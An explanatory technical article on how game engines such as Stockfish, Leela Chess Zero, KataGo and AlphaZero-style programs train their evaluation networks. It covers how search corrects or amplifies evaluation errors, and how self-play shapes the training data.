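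Engine developers also filter non-quiet positions out of the training data. If two positions differ only in that one has Black's queen on a square where a white pawn can take it, a search scores them about nine pawns apart. To match both scores, the network would have to learn to detect the capture, which quiescence search will find anyway. Training on such pairs uses up a small network's capacity and may distort its scores for quiet positions.

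For the March 2023 network, Xu (2023), in *Dev Builds » 20230329-1937*, describes several filters that Stockfish applied to data from Leela. The exact rules varied between batches:

- Training skipped the first 30 plies of each game.
- A depth-6 search picked out positions whose best move was a capture, and the filter dropped them.
- It also dropped positions with only one legal move, or only one good one.

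Xu gives no reason for skipping the early moves. A likely reason is that many games share the same opening positions, while deep search lines end well past the opening. The 2021 training run on Leela's data also randomly skipped an average of 14 positions for every one it used. This reduces the number of nearly identical positions from the same game. Training on such positions led AlphaGo's value network to memorise results.

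Filtering makes the data narrower, so engineers also add variety. Xu's data included games of double Fischer random chess, in which each side's back-row pieces are shuffled separately. Smaller engines commonly start their training games with random moves, as Prokopakop does. McMonigle gives four plies of random moves as typical.

In *Study of the Proper NNUE Dataset*, Tan and Watkinson Medina used another source of variety for xiangqi, or Chinese chess. They took positions from 44,000 grandmaster games and 30,000 engine games and played every legal move from each position, including the bad ones. This produces the kind of position that a search tree contains and real games lack. They then discarded any position where a king was in check, or where the raw score differed by more than 60 centipawns from the quiescence score or by more than 70 from the score of a normal search.

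### What happens when the match is poor

Tan and Watkinson Medina report that unfiltered data "drastically ruins" training. The error stays high, and the engine gives up pieces for no reason and miscounts material. If the data contain only balanced positions, they write, an engine will give up two rooks and still rate the position as equal, because it was never trained on positions with such a deficit. They recommend that at least 40% of positions be unbalanced by more than a pawn. Their network beat the handwritten evaluator it learned from by about 100 Elo, but they give no rating for a network trained without the filters, so the size of the effect on playing strength is unknown.

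Practitioners' reports are less dramatic on average. Niels Abildskov reported that his engine, Loki, walked into checkmate and gave away its queen after he trained a network on search scores instead of raw evaluations. He suspected the tactics in his data. Kreuzer suspected a bug, since the engine did this even when searching. Abildskov then found that some of his scores had the wrong sign, but fixing them did not solve the problem, so Loki is poor evidence about tactical data. When Kreuzer replaced each of his own positions with the quiet one at the end of its quiescence search, he measured "a clear gain" that "wasn't a huge difference". McMonigle got better results, in limited tests, by dropping positions where the game continued with a tactical move.

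Once a basic filter is in place, refining it adds only a few Elo points. The network with Xu's new filters gained about 1.6 Elo in fast games and 3.2 in slower ones, by the Elo formula. Some of that gain may come from the extra data the network was also trained on. Stockfish's tests also stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, which tends to inflate the measured gains of changes that pass.

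Filtering can also remove too many positions. One contributor to Apostol's thread says that the best Stockfish networks of mid-2021 were trained on Leela's games mixed with positions where the raw evaluation disagreed with the search, which developers called the "wrong" data set. A filter that drops every such disagreement would also drop positions that could correct the network's positional misjudgements.

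### Handing lopsided positions to another evaluator

Stockfish used the network for every position for less than a day. Later on 6 August 2020, the developers restricted it to positions with fairly balanced material and returned the rest to the handwritten evaluator. *Dev Builds » 20200806-1946* (MJZ1977, 2020) gives speed as the reason for this hybrid, rather than bad scores from the network. The handwritten evaluator was faster, especially when one side was far ahead. The change gained about 18 Elo in fast games and 11 in slower ones.

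Stockfish's handwritten evaluator had a weakness in fortresses, positions where the side with less material can't win but can't be broken down either. A material count makes them look won for the side with more material. *Use NNUE more for fortresses*, on Next Chess Move, a site that tracks changes to Stockfish, describes a patch that used the network in more positions as moves went by without a capture or pawn move. If the handwritten evaluator scored a position as winning but the engine only shuffled its pieces, the engine switched to the network.

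Stockfish removed its handwritten evaluator in August 2023. By then the evaluator was about 250 Elo weaker than the network, according to the project documentation quoted in *SF wiki exploration*, and the engine used it only for nearly decided positions. Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation* reports that removing it lost about 2 Elo, in three tests of 100,000 games each, and deleted roughly a quarter of the code. Version 16.1, the first release without it, used a second, smaller network for easily decided positions, again for speed.

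The fortress problem came back with the small network. *Dev Builds » 20260504-0632* (anematode, 2026) describes a game in which Stockfish misjudged a fortress. The material difference was above the threshold in every position it searched, so the small network scored all of them and searching deeper never brought in the better evaluator. The developers removed the small network in May 2026, although Stockfish lost about 3 Elo in fast games and half a point in very long ones. The engine ran 2.5% slower without it, and anematode argues that this slowdown alone should have lost more Elo, so the small network's errors must have been doing some harm. Average results hid the problem because few games depend on a fortress.

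### The networks in Stockfish 19

Stockfish 19, the newest release, came out in 2026 and uses a single network for all positions. The Stockfish project reports that the engine as a whole gained up to 44 Elo over version 18. The network keeps inputs based on the kings and pieces but adds inputs for pairs of pawns and for threats. The threat inputs, which arrived with version 18, are on when one piece attacks the square another piece occupies (sscg13, 2025, *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949*). Developers have also begun to imitate during training the rounding to small whole numbers used in play, so that the network learns under the same limits.

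The 2020 network had to infer every attack from the positions of the pieces or leave it to the search. The new network receives this information directly through its threat inputs, so it relies a little less on the search. The measured gain from these inputs rose from 2 Elo in fast games to 4 in slower ones and 7 in very long ones, which suggests that deep search does not make them redundant. The last figure is the least certain because it comes from about 12,500 games in which both sides accidentally had half the usual memory.

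A change to the development version in August 2026 followed the same pattern. *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620* (tony, 2026) reports that the new, slower network lost narrowly across 376,800 fast games but won across 71,720 very long ones. A slower network reduces search depth, which hurts the engine when time is short. With more time, the lost depth matters less and the more accurate scores matter more. The quality of the evaluator therefore still matters even at over 500 million positions a second, the speed Stockfish reports on the fastest hardware.

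## When does search correct an evaluator's errors, and when does it seek them out?

Stockfish's search makes up for many of its network's errors by following lines until an advantage shows on the board. But a search also picks the move with the best score, and that score may be high only because the evaluator has overrated the position. Which effect is stronger depends largely on where in the game the evaluator is accurate and on whether similar positions share its errors.

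### A bound on the cost of errors

Control theory has a standard result for a single decision-maker. Suppose that the evaluator is never off by more than ε, and that a reward one step later counts for only γ times as much, where γ (the discount factor) lies between 0 and 1. The player looks h steps ahead, scores the positions reached there and takes the first step of the best line. Over the whole future, this player loses at most

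2γ^h · ε / (1 − γ)

compared with perfect play.

An error of ε that lies h steps ahead shifts the current estimate of a move by γ^h · ε. In the worst case, the evaluator overrates a bad move by that much and underrates the best move by the same amount, so one decision loses at most 2γ^h · ε. The same loss can recur at every later step, so the discounted losses can add up to 2γ^h · ε · (1 + γ + γ² + …), which equals the formula above. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 1.8 for one step of look-ahead, 0.70 for ten and 0.24 for twenty.

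Dimitri Bertsekas, a control theorist, argues in *Lessons from AlphaZero for Optimal, Model Predictive, and Adaptive Control* (2022) that look-ahead usually does much better than this bound. He starts from Bellman's equation, which sets the value of a position equal to the value of the best option available from it. The true values solve this equation, and the evaluator is a guess at the solution. One-step look-ahead with the evaluator picks a move in every position. Once those moves are fixed, there is no best option left to choose, so the equation becomes linear. Its solution is the value of playing those moves.

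This procedure is Newton's method, which solves a difficult equation by replacing it with a linear one at the current guess. It converges very fast near a solution. For x² = 2, one step from a guess of 1.5, which is off by 0.086, gives 1.4167, which is off by 0.0025. In the same way, a player that looks ahead can be far closer to perfect than its evaluator. Searching deeper improves the guess that the Newton step starts from.

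The fast convergence holds only if the guess is already good. Bertsekas's argument also fits chess less well than it fits a single-player problem or a game against an opponent with fixed replies, because Newton's method can fail to converge when one side maximises and the other minimises.

### Why the bound gives no guarantee in chess or Go

A win on move 200 of a board game counts as much as a win on move 50, so the discount factor γ is 1. Then γ^h is 1 at every depth h, the bound's denominator is zero, and the bound is infinite.

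Under perfect play, every chess position is worth +1, 0 or −1. If an evaluator were always off by less than 0.5, it would never rate a drawn position above a won one, and a program could play perfectly by looking one move ahead. Real evaluators make larger errors in some positions. With such errors, a program could in the worst case make a losing blunder at any search depth short of the end of the game, so this argument doesn't help much in predicting when search will correct an evaluator's errors.

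Search must therefore help by reaching positions that are already decided or easy to judge, which works only if it gets far enough. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) reports that even in Go endgames, KataGo, a very strong program, succeeded only 90.8% of the time in matches against an exact solver.

Errors change a decision only when they differ between the moves the program is comparing. If the evaluator overrates every position in the tree by 0.3, the program plays the same moves as it would with a perfect evaluator.

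### The optimiser's curse

Suppose a program compares several moves of equal value, using an evaluator whose errors are independent and average zero. The highest score will still be too high on average, because it belongs to the move with the largest upward error. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimiser's curse in 2006.

| Number of equal options | Average overrating of the best-looking one |
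|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ |
| 100 | 2.51σ |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ |

If σ is 0.1 on the scale from −1 to +1, the highest-scoring of 100 even positions gets about +0.25. Choosing it does no harm if the positions really are equal. But suppose one more move is truly worth +0.1. It gets the highest score 32% of the time when compared with 10 moves worth 0, but only 8% of the time when compared with 100. Considering more options therefore makes the winner's score less trustworthy and a slightly better move harder to find. The same effect occurs when a developer samples many answers from a language model and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest.

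Smith and Winkler propose shrinking each estimate towards its prior expectation. If the options' true values vary as much as the errors do, the best guess lies halfway between the score and the prior expectation. Shrinking all scores by the same proportion towards the same value makes them more accurate but leaves their order unchanged. The choice improves only if the program has a reason to expect more from some options than from others, or to trust some scores more. A policy network can supply such expectations.

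In a two-player game, the opponent's choices bias the score downward. Say the program has 10 moves, Black has 10 replies to each, and all 100 resulting positions are equally good. Minimax first takes the lowest of the 10 scores after each move, which is too low by 1.54σ on average, and then takes the highest of those 10 results. The final score is about 0.7σ too low. A single reply that wrongly looks good for Black can make a move's score too low, while a bad move looks good only if the evaluator overrates the position after every reply.

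This protects a program against isolated errors that make its own moves look too good. Suppose the evaluator badly overrates one position in 1,000, at random. A player with no opponent who compares 1,000 options will meet at least one such position 63% of the time, and will probably choose it. In chess, where each move has about 30 replies, the evaluator would have to overrate the positions after all 30 for a bad move to look good. But if the error comes from a feature those positions share, the evaluator can overrate all of them together. A blind spot is therefore more dangerous than random error of the same average size, and extra search only partly protects against an opponent who aims for it.

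### When deeper search gives worse decisions

Around 1980, Donald Beal and Dana Nau each found, in models much simpler than chess, that searching deeper with minimax can make a program's judgement worse. Nau called this effect pathology.

Every position is won or lost, and each player always has two moves. A position is won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. The true results of the two moves are independent, and 61.8% of positions at every level of the tree are won for the side to move. The evaluator misjudges 10% of positions at random.

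To recognise a lost position from one ply ahead, the evaluator has to judge the positions after both moves correctly. It fails 19% of the time instead of 10%. Won positions do better, with an error rate of 7%, but overall the errors increase:

| Search depth in plies | Positions misjudged |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% |
| 1 | 11.7% |
| 2 | 14.1% |
| 3 | 16.0% |
| 4 | 19.3% |

The example depends on the two moves having unrelated results. In chess, a player who is a rook ahead usually has many winning moves, and a player who is a rook behind has none. Suppose both moves always have the same result and everything else is unchanged. After two plies, the program then misjudges only 3.6% of won positions and 2.0% of lost ones. A won position now has two winning moves, and the evaluator has to misjudge both for the program to miss the win. Beal showed in 1982 that minimax can go from harmful to helpful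 when positions with the same result are clustered in this way.

Judea Pearl analysed the problem in 1983 and pointed to early endings. Real games contain traps, such as a checkmate in the middle of the game tree, whose value is certain rather than estimated. A deeper search finds more of these traps. Chess evaluators also tend to become more accurate as fewer pieces remain on the board.

These features explain why chess programs get stronger with more search, but they don't rule out pathology everywhere. In a 2010 study, Nau and colleagues tested two chess endgames, the board game kalah, and a sliding-tile puzzle, and found situations in each where looking further ahead led to worse decisions.

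### Taking the best score or the average

If the evaluator misjudges a position by 0.8 and minimax carries that score up the tree, the move's value is off by 0.8. MCTS averages the evaluations instead, so with 100 positions under a move, a single error of 0.8 shifts the move's value by only 0.008. If all 100 evaluations have independent random errors, the error in their average is typically a tenth the size of the error in one evaluation. Averaging does not reduce an error that all 100 positions share.

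Averaging can also hide a refutation. Suppose that a move has 20 replies, of which 19 leave the program at +0.4 and one refutes the move, leaving it at −1. The move is worth −1, but the plain average is +0.33. *Monte-Carlo Game Tree Search* (Hsu, 2025) explains that bad replies should not count towards a position's value, but a program can't tell from a few samples which ones are bad. MCTS therefore gives more visits to whatever looks best for the side to move. Once 90% of the visits go to the refutation, the average is −0.86. According to Gelly and Silver, the search converges on the optimal tree given infinite memory and computation, but in a real game, time can run out while the average is still misleading.

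MCTS also tends to correct overrated moves better than underrated ones because of how it allocates visits. An overrated move attracts visits, and evaluating the positions further down often lowers its estimated value. The search has little chance to correct its estimate of an underrated move because it visits that move so rarely.

A low probability from the policy network has the same effect. KataGo's notes on its methods show a position where an older network gave the correct move a probability of 0.008%. Suppose the search scores an untried move 0.1 below the current best one and uses AlphaGo Zero's selection formula with c = 1. The bonus for an untried move is P · √N, where P is the move's probability and N is the number of visits to the position. For this move, the bonus reaches 0.1 only after about 1.6 million visits. Until then, the search doesn't try the move, so the value network's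 evaluation of it has no effect.

### A network that finds the move and then drops it

The policy network can be wrong even when the value network would have been right. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) studied a 15-layer Leela network. Earlier research had found that this network, in a single run and without outside search, represents later moves of the best line and uses them to choose the first move.

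Sandmann and colleagues passed each layer's signals directly to the network's output stage to see which move it would choose without the later layers. In many chess puzzles, a middle layer favoured the winning move, but the full network chose a different one. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, whose solutions were mostly checks, captures and sacrifices. In 68.3% of cases, the network replaced the solution with a quiet move.

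The internal look-ahead still worked in these positions. When Sandmann and colleagues altered the signals on the squares of later moves in the winning line, the first move became less likely, much as in puzzles the network solved. But the late layers increasingly favoured safe play. Pushing the network's internal signals away from this preference recovered 71.7% of the forgotten solutions.

A very small search would have helped too. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's value output rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move it chose, so comparing those two positions would have been enough to prefer the right move. The figure is probably higher than it would be for policy errors in general, because the researchers kept only puzzles in which the network found the rest of the solution after being given the first move. Still, this is a clear case of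 search using a network's value output to correct its less reliable policy output.

### Early and late in a game

*PokaiTrainer* (Yu, 2026) directly measures where search removes evaluation errors in a program for competitive Pokémon. In the doubles format, each player controls two creatures at a time, and both players choose their actions simultaneously. Chance affects the results, and each player has some information hidden from the other. Yu trained a network by self-play and combined it with a search suited to such games.

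Yu's program needs search to play well. Yu tested a series of policy networks without search against a simple program that looks one turn ahead and counts material, and the simple program won 71% of the games. With search, every version of Yu's program beat its own policy network.

Yu measured the effect on evaluation with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the result. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always predicts 50% gets 0.25. In games against people, the value network scored 0.214 and the search scored 0.171. The search scored 0.22 on the first three turns, which is barely better than guessing, but 0.10 from the eighth turn on.

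Yu then took 33 late endgame positions for which an exact calculation gave a range containing the true value. For the worst network, 79% of direct estimates fell outside the position's range. With a modest search budget, every network's estimates fell inside it, because the search reached enough finished games that the evaluator's errors had almost no effect.

Search could not correct the network's errors early in the game. On a scale from −1 to +1, an early version of the network overestimated its results by 0.28 on the first two turns, but by only 0.01 after the seventh. Neither more training nor deeper search removed the early overestimate. It may not have lost the network many games, because overestimating every move equally doesn't change the choice between them.

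Extra search also helped less against people than against the program itself. With eight times its usual search budget, a wider choice of its own moves and more precise calculations, the program won 59.6% of games against its normal version. Against human opponents online, the stronger setting won 60.0% of 75 matches, and the normal setting won 58.7% of another 75. These samples are too small to rule out a moderate improvement, but testing a program against its own network can make extra search look more valuable than it is.

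### Searching against one's own network

The board game Stratego shows how large this problem can become. Each player arranges 40 pieces whose types the opponent can't see. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) introduces Ataraxos, a program that beat the most decorated human player by 15 wins to 1, with 4 draws.

Before each move, Ataraxos uses a network trained for the purpose to generate many guesses of the hidden pieces. For every candidate move, it plays the game forward from these guesses, using its own move network for both sides. It then averages the value network's estimates of the positions it reaches. The version that played the match used 1,000 of these playouts, each 40 plies long.

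Ataraxos does not simply play the move with the highest average. It subtracts a penalty for straying from the probabilities that its move network gave before the search. Leaving out a second, weaker penalty, the new probability of a move a is proportional to

P(a) · e^(Q(a)/β)

where P(a) is the network's probability, Q(a) is the average from the search, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.02, the value Ataraxos used, a move that the network rates 20 times less likely than another needs a Q that is 0.06 higher to draw level.

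| Version of Ataraxos | Elo |
|---|---|
| Network without search | 2,095 |
| Search with the penalty, β = 0.02 | 2,218 |
| Search with a stronger penalty, β = 0.05 | 2,160 |
| Search without this penalty | 1,733 |

With the penalty, search added 123 points. Without it, the program fell 362 points below the bare network, for an expected score of 11% against that network. Sokota and colleagues explain that the search overfits to quirks of its own move network. It finds moves that work well against the replies this network would make, but other opponents reply differently.

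This goes beyond the optimiser's curse, because averaging more playouts would only give a more precise estimate of how well a move does against the wrong opponent. Chess and Go programs are less prone to this problem, since their searches look for the opponent's best reply instead of sampling typical ones. Stratego is also a special case because it has hidden information, so the right move depends on what each player believes about the other's pieces. Still, the result is an example of search producing bad play from a good evaluator.

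Results from the single-player card game Slay the Spire 2 support the case for caution. The player builds a deck and uses it to fight a series of enemies, and luck plays a large part. *AlphaDefect* (Chen, Yu and Komiyama, 2026) trained a separate network for each of six characters. Without search, the networks won 62% to 77% of games at the highest standard difficulty. Searching in the hardest fights added 2.7 to 5.8 percentage points to their win rates.

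For three of the characters, the search picks the most probable move under the Stratego formula, which is the move that maximises log P(a) + Q(a)/β. For the other three, the search overrules the network only if another move's average advantage exceeds two standard errors. If the moves are equally good and the errors are normally distributed, a given alternative passes that test by luck about 2% of the time. The rule guards well against random error in the estimates, but it can't detect an error that the value network repeats in every playout, because such an error doesn't add to the spread between playouts.

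Chen and colleagues suspect that errors of this kind now limit their search. Raising the budget from 32 simulations to 128 or 256 changed the win rate by less than half a point, though the uncertainty was nearly three points either way. Two separate searches of the same position chose the same move 94% of the time, so chance played little part in the choice. Even a search that could see the true order of the cards and other future events won only 2.8 points more. That leaves the value network, but when they retrained part of it and its predictions on recorded positions became more accurate, the search got no stronger. Better average accuracy may not help if the errors that affect decisions stay the same.

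### Corrections learned during the search

Each search below a position produces a second estimate of its value. Some programs record the difference between this estimate and the evaluator's score, and use it to adjust the scores of similar positions.

Since 2024, Stockfish has used search results to correct its network's scores, a technique called correction history. Suppose the network scores a position at +80 centipawns and the search below it returns +50. Stockfish stores part of this 30-point difference in a table, under the position's pawn structure and the side to move. If later searches of positions with the same pawns also return lower scores than the network, the stored correction grows. Stockfish adds the correction to the network's score whenever that pawn structure recurs. Other tables do the same for the placement of other pieces and for recent moves. Deeper searches change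 the tables more, and Stockfish doesn't update them from positions where the best move is a capture, since the difference there probably comes from a single tactic.

KataGo uses a similar method called subtree value bias correction. For each position n in the tree that has been searched further, KataGo calculates

error(n) = network's value of n − average value of the positions below n

It groups positions by the local situation: who moved last, where the last two moves were, the stones in the 5-by-5 area around the last move, which of those stones are one move from capture, and any point that the ko rule forbids. Within a group, it averages the errors, giving more weight to positions with more visits below them. It then subtracts a fraction λ of that average from the network's value for each position in the group.

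For example, a group has three positions with errors of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, and with 100, 25 and 4 visits below them. If each error is weighted by the square root of the visits, the weights are 10, 5 and 2, and the weighted average error is about 0.25. With λ = 0.5, KataGo lowers each value in the group by about 0.12. A new position that the network rates at +0.40 enters the search at about +0.28. In early tests, the method appeared to add 20 to 60 Elo points.

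This correction makes use of the shared errors that averaging can't remove. If the network misjudges the same local fight in hundreds of positions, the search can resolve the fight in some of them and use the results to improve its estimates in the rest. The correction can go wrong when it groups positions that have the same stones around the last move but differ in a distant part of the board that decides the fight. In a later release, KataGo stopped applying the correction after a pass, because a pass has no local pattern to tell positions apart.

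Both methods also depend on the search reaching some positions that are scored correctly. If the evaluator makes the same mistake in every position the search reaches, the deeper scores agree with the shallow one and the recorded error is zero.

An experimental feature added to KataGo in October 2025 gets around this with the user's help. Someone analysing a game can play out a line by hand until KataGo recognises a good move that it had missed. If the feature is on (it is off by default), KataGo stores what it found, so when the user steps back to an earlier position, the search is much more likely to find the move there too.

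## What changes when the evaluator is retrained on the engine's own play?

The corrections an engine records during a search last for one game at most and do not change the network. AlphaZero-style programs instead train the network on their own games, so it keeps what the searches found. Each network learns from play somewhat stronger than its own, which keeps the training data close to the games the program will play. But the network learns little about positions that do not come up in the training games.

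### The AlphaZero loop

A search guided by the network usually finds better moves than the network would pick alone. For every position in a self-play game, the program stores the final result z and the search's move probabilities π. These come from the visit counts:

π(a) = N(a)^(1/τ) / Σ N(b)^(1/τ)

N(a) is the number of visits to move a, the sum runs over all legal moves, and τ is a temperature. At τ = 1 the probabilities are proportional to the visits. The network gives its own move probabilities p and a value v for the same position, and training adjusts its weights θ to reduce

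(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term moves the network's predicted value towards the game's result, and the second moves its move probabilities towards the search's. The last term, weight decay, penalises large weights to limit overfitting.

Suppose a search gives three moves 560, 160 and 80 of its 800 visits, so π is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The network had assigned the moves probabilities p of (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) and valued the position at +0.2, and the side to move went on to win. The value term of the loss is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The policy term is 1.18, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.80 if p matched π exactly. Training therefore shifts probability from the second move to the first and raises the network's value for the position. The next search starts from these better estimates and can find moves that the previous one missed.

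The loop depends on the value output, because the search improves on the network's moves only if the values it uses are accurate enough (Trudeau and Bowling, 2023, *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*). Yet the value output gets less information than the move output, because a game yields new search probabilities π at every move but only one result z. KataGo's creator, David Wu, describes one remedy in Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. KataGo trains its move predictions on fewer turns per game and uses the saved computation to play more games.

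### Why the training data keep up with the player

A value network learns how games end between the players in its training data. When the engine generates that data itself, the players improve with every round of retraining, unlike those in a fixed set of human games. AlphaGo Zero's first games were random, so its first values described who wins between random players. It trained only on its most recent 500,000 games, so the weak early ones soon dropped out. At any stage, most of its training positions came from players about as strong as itself.

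A chess network that plays without search can get weaker after training on positions from outside its own games. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) trained copies of a strong Leela network for 2,000 steps each. One copy learned the solutions to Lichess puzzles. Its accuracy on new puzzles rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but it lost 730 of 1,000 games to the original network and its rating fell by 258 Elo points. The best copies trained by self-play gained about 1 percentage point on the puzzles and about 17 Elo. Miłosz and colleagues blame the mismatch between puzzle positions and those that arise in the network's own games. But the puzzle-trained copy also learned by imitating solutions, while the self-play copies learned from the values of the positions they reached, so the mismatch may not explain the whole loss.

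### AlphaGo Zero against a network trained on human games

To separate the effect of self-play from that of a better network design, DeepMind trained a second network with AlphaGo Zero's architecture on games from the internet Go server it had used for AlphaGo. The AlphaGo Zero paper reports how well both networks predicted the moves and results of professional games that neither had trained on:

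| Network | Professional moves predicted | Squared error on results |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Trained by self-play | 49.0% | 0.177 |

On this error scale, predicting that every game was even would score 0.25. The self-play network predicted who would win more accurately than the human-trained network, even though it had never trained on a human game, but it was less accurate at predicting professionals' moves. The self-play program also became stronger than the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training.

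AlphaGo Zero's better predictions of results may come from the number of training games rather than from stronger play in them. It generated 4.9 million games in that three-day run, about 30 times as many as in AlphaGo's human data set. To keep the human-trained network from memorising results, DeepMind also cut the weight of its value error to one hundredth. With far more human games, the gap in prediction accuracy might be smaller.

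DeepMind (2017) announced that AlphaGo Zero had won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that defeated Lee Sedol. That result is weaker evidence about the effect of human data, because the older program also had a weaker network design. AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison because it used much the same algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but began with human games. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat Master 89–11.

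### Positions that neither side chooses to enter

In self-play, both sides use the same network and so share its errors. Suppose Black can enter a winning position that the network rates as lost for Black. Black avoids it, and White has no reason to stop Black from entering it. No game passes through the position, so no result corrects the value. If the network instead rates a lost position as won for Black, Black enters it and loses, and training lowers the value. Self-play training is therefore good at correcting positions the network overrates for the player who can enter them, but poor at correcting those it underrates for that player. An outside opponent who plays Black and doesn't share the error can enter the underrated position and win.

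Self-play can reinforce only the moves it tries, so it rarely corrects a network that gives the right move a very low probability. Miłosz and colleagues took 6,840 puzzle positions where the original network chose a wrong move and checked which ones self-play had fixed. Their main method fixed about 41% of the positions where the network had given the solution a probability above 30%, about 4% of those between 5% and 15%, and none of the 390 below 5%. These networks trained without search. Search would have found some of the missing moves, but a search guided by the same network also neglects moves with very low probabilities.

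Self-play can become extremely narrow when nothing encourages variety. Chess has 197,281 possible four-ply sequences from the starting position, and about 22,000 of them were needed to cover 95% of the original network's probability. After self-play without any such encouragement, a single sequence had 99.9%. The narrowing had little visible effect on the ratings of the two copies trained this way. One finished 10 Elo above the original and the other finished level with it, with error margins of about 8 points. Two other copies were trained with a penalty for abandoning moves that the original network considered promising. This kept about 1,400 sequences in play, and the copies gained 12 and 17 Elo.

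### Exploration noise and sampled moves

AlphaZero adds variety in two ways. Before each search, it mixes random noise d into the network's probabilities for the moves available on the board:

P = (1 − ε) · p + ε · d

It also samples its first few moves in proportion to their visits, instead of always playing the most visited one.

A search of 800 visits with an exploration constant of 1 would never try a good move that the network gives a probability of 0.0001 and a value 0.1 below the best move's. If the noise has a weight ε of 0.25 and happens to put 0.4 on this move, the move's probability rises to 0.1 and it gets about 25 visits. Early in a game, the program would then play it about 3% of the time. Later in the game, the program would search the move but play another, unless those visits changed its value.

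Trudeau and Bowling measured the consequence in Connect Four, where their AlphaZero sampled the first ten moves. The number of different positions in its games began to fall abruptly at exactly that depth. More sampling would cover more positions, but the games would contain more bad moves and their results would reflect a weaker player. Miłosz and colleagues found the same tradeoff with an entropy bonus, a standard reward for spreading probability over all legal moves. Without their adjustment to the sampling temperature, the highest bonus setting lowered playing strength by 576 Elo.

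### Varied openings, komi and starting positions

KataGo varies its self-play games. It plays the first few moves from the policy network without search, and occasionally branches off from a game by choosing a different move. It also varies komi, the points White receives for moving second. Most games use a komi near 7, but about one in twenty draws it from a much wider range. The same board position can be a win under one komi and a loss under another, so the network has to learn to judge who is ahead at different values. When Trudeau and Bowling added the varied openings and branches to AlphaZero in Connect Four, it learned only slightly faster.

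The Go-Exploit method starts many of its training games from positions in an archive. One version fills the archive with positions from earlier games, and another uses positions that came up only during searches. Starting at a random position deep in the game lets the program practice there without having to play badly to get there. The games are also shorter, so in 9×9 Go, Go-Exploit finished about twice as many per training step and learned from about twice as many results.

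At the end of training, the four variants of Go-Exploit scored 64% to 67% against AlphaZero in 9×9 Go, equivalent to about 100 to 120 Elo, and 59% to 64% in Connect Four. In Go, the value network's average squared error on positions from games was 0.214 to 0.241, compared with 0.293 for AlphaZero. On positions reached during search, it was 0.165 to 0.179, compared with 0.244. Each network was tested on its own games, which may not have been equally hard to predict. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of wider coverage from the effect of more game results.

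Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026) later reran the comparison in three games and found a smaller benefit, which they report in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*. Go-Exploit was ahead of AlphaZero early in training, but by the end it was behind by 20 Elo in 9×9 Go and 38 in Hex, and ahead only in Othello, by 20. They suggest that a strong program already handles most positions in its archive, so it rarely learns anything from one chosen at random.

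Their alternative restarts games from positions the program misjudged. They define a position's regret as the average squared difference between the final result and the search's values from that position to the end of the game. If a program rates its last five positions at +0.6, +0.6, +0.6, −0.2 and −0.9 and then loses, which counts as −1, the regret of the first is 1.67. If it had rated all five at −0.9, the regret would be 0.01. An extra network output learns to rank positions by regret, including ones that appeared only in the search. Half of the training games start from a small store of high-ranking positions.

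| Test (score against the named program) | AlphaZero | Go-Exploit | Regret-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 Go, against KataGo | 45.5% | 49.5% | 53.6% |
| 10×10 Othello, against an alpha-beta program | 51.7% | 52.9% | 57.8% |
| 11×11 Hex, against MoHex | 83.6% | 89.2% | 91.1% |
| 9×9 Go, extra training of a strong network, against KataGo | 70.2% | 69.2% | 78.2% |

The strong network scored 69.3% before the extra training. Compared with that baseline, the last row shows that more ordinary self-play barely improved it, while restarts from misjudged positions added about 80 Elo.

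Tsai and colleagues also report that the average regret of stored Go positions fell from 0.655 to 0.296 before the positions left the store. Some of that fall would have happened without any learning, since a position often enters the store because of one unusual game. Regret can also reveal an error only after a game has contradicted the network. If both sides misjudge a kind of position and always avoid it, no game will reveal the error.

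Someone who knows where the network is weak can choose the starting positions by hand. Wu did this for problem 120 of the *Igo Hatsuyōron*, an 18th-century collection of Go problems. The problem includes a chain of more than a dozen stones that has only one liberty left, but capturing it right away would be bad for the opponent. This almost never happens in ordinary games, and Wu calls a normally trained program "basically hopeless" at it. Wu trained KataGo for a week on games that all began from the problem, and about halfway through, KataGo started to play promising moves that Wu had not seen in earlier analyses. Volunteers continued the training for months. KataGo's developers have also added positions with rings of stones to its training.

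Wu also spent several months training a network only for 9×9 Go, on a wide variety of positions, including many that KataGo had misjudged. The network became much better, but in many side lines it still gives one player a winning chance of around 70%. A perfect evaluator would give 0% or 100% wherever a draw is impossible.

### Leela's transformer networks

Leela Chess Zero's strongest networks are now transformers, the type of network behind language models. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. The network processes the 64 squares as separate units, and at each layer it calculates how much each square should draw on information from every other. It also learns to adjust these amounts according to the position, so squares a bishop's move apart can be closely linked even if they are in opposite corners.

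In matches of 2,000 games at each of three time limits, Leela with a transformer of 191 million weights beat Leela with an older network of similar size by 105 to 112 Elo. The lead was about the same when both had four times as long to search, so the extra time did not make up for the older network's errors.

Leela with transformer networks has also won tournaments that included Stockfish. It beat Stockfish in the final of the 11th Top Chess Engine Championship Cup, a knockout event with 32 engines, and won the championship's sixth and seventh Swiss events, which had about 40 engines each. Short events like these don't settle which engine is stronger overall, and Monroe and colleagues still say that Stockfish is generally considered the strongest.

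Monroe and colleagues trained their network on a fixed set of games from a 2024 self-play run instead of running the loop themselves, because generating games takes by far the most compute. They used only games played after that run had stopped getting much stronger. A smaller transformer had produced these games, searching 600 positions per move. The new network surpassed both the one that generated its data and those that had won the tournaments. This suggests that the games from a loop that has levelled off can still contain more than its own network was able to learn.

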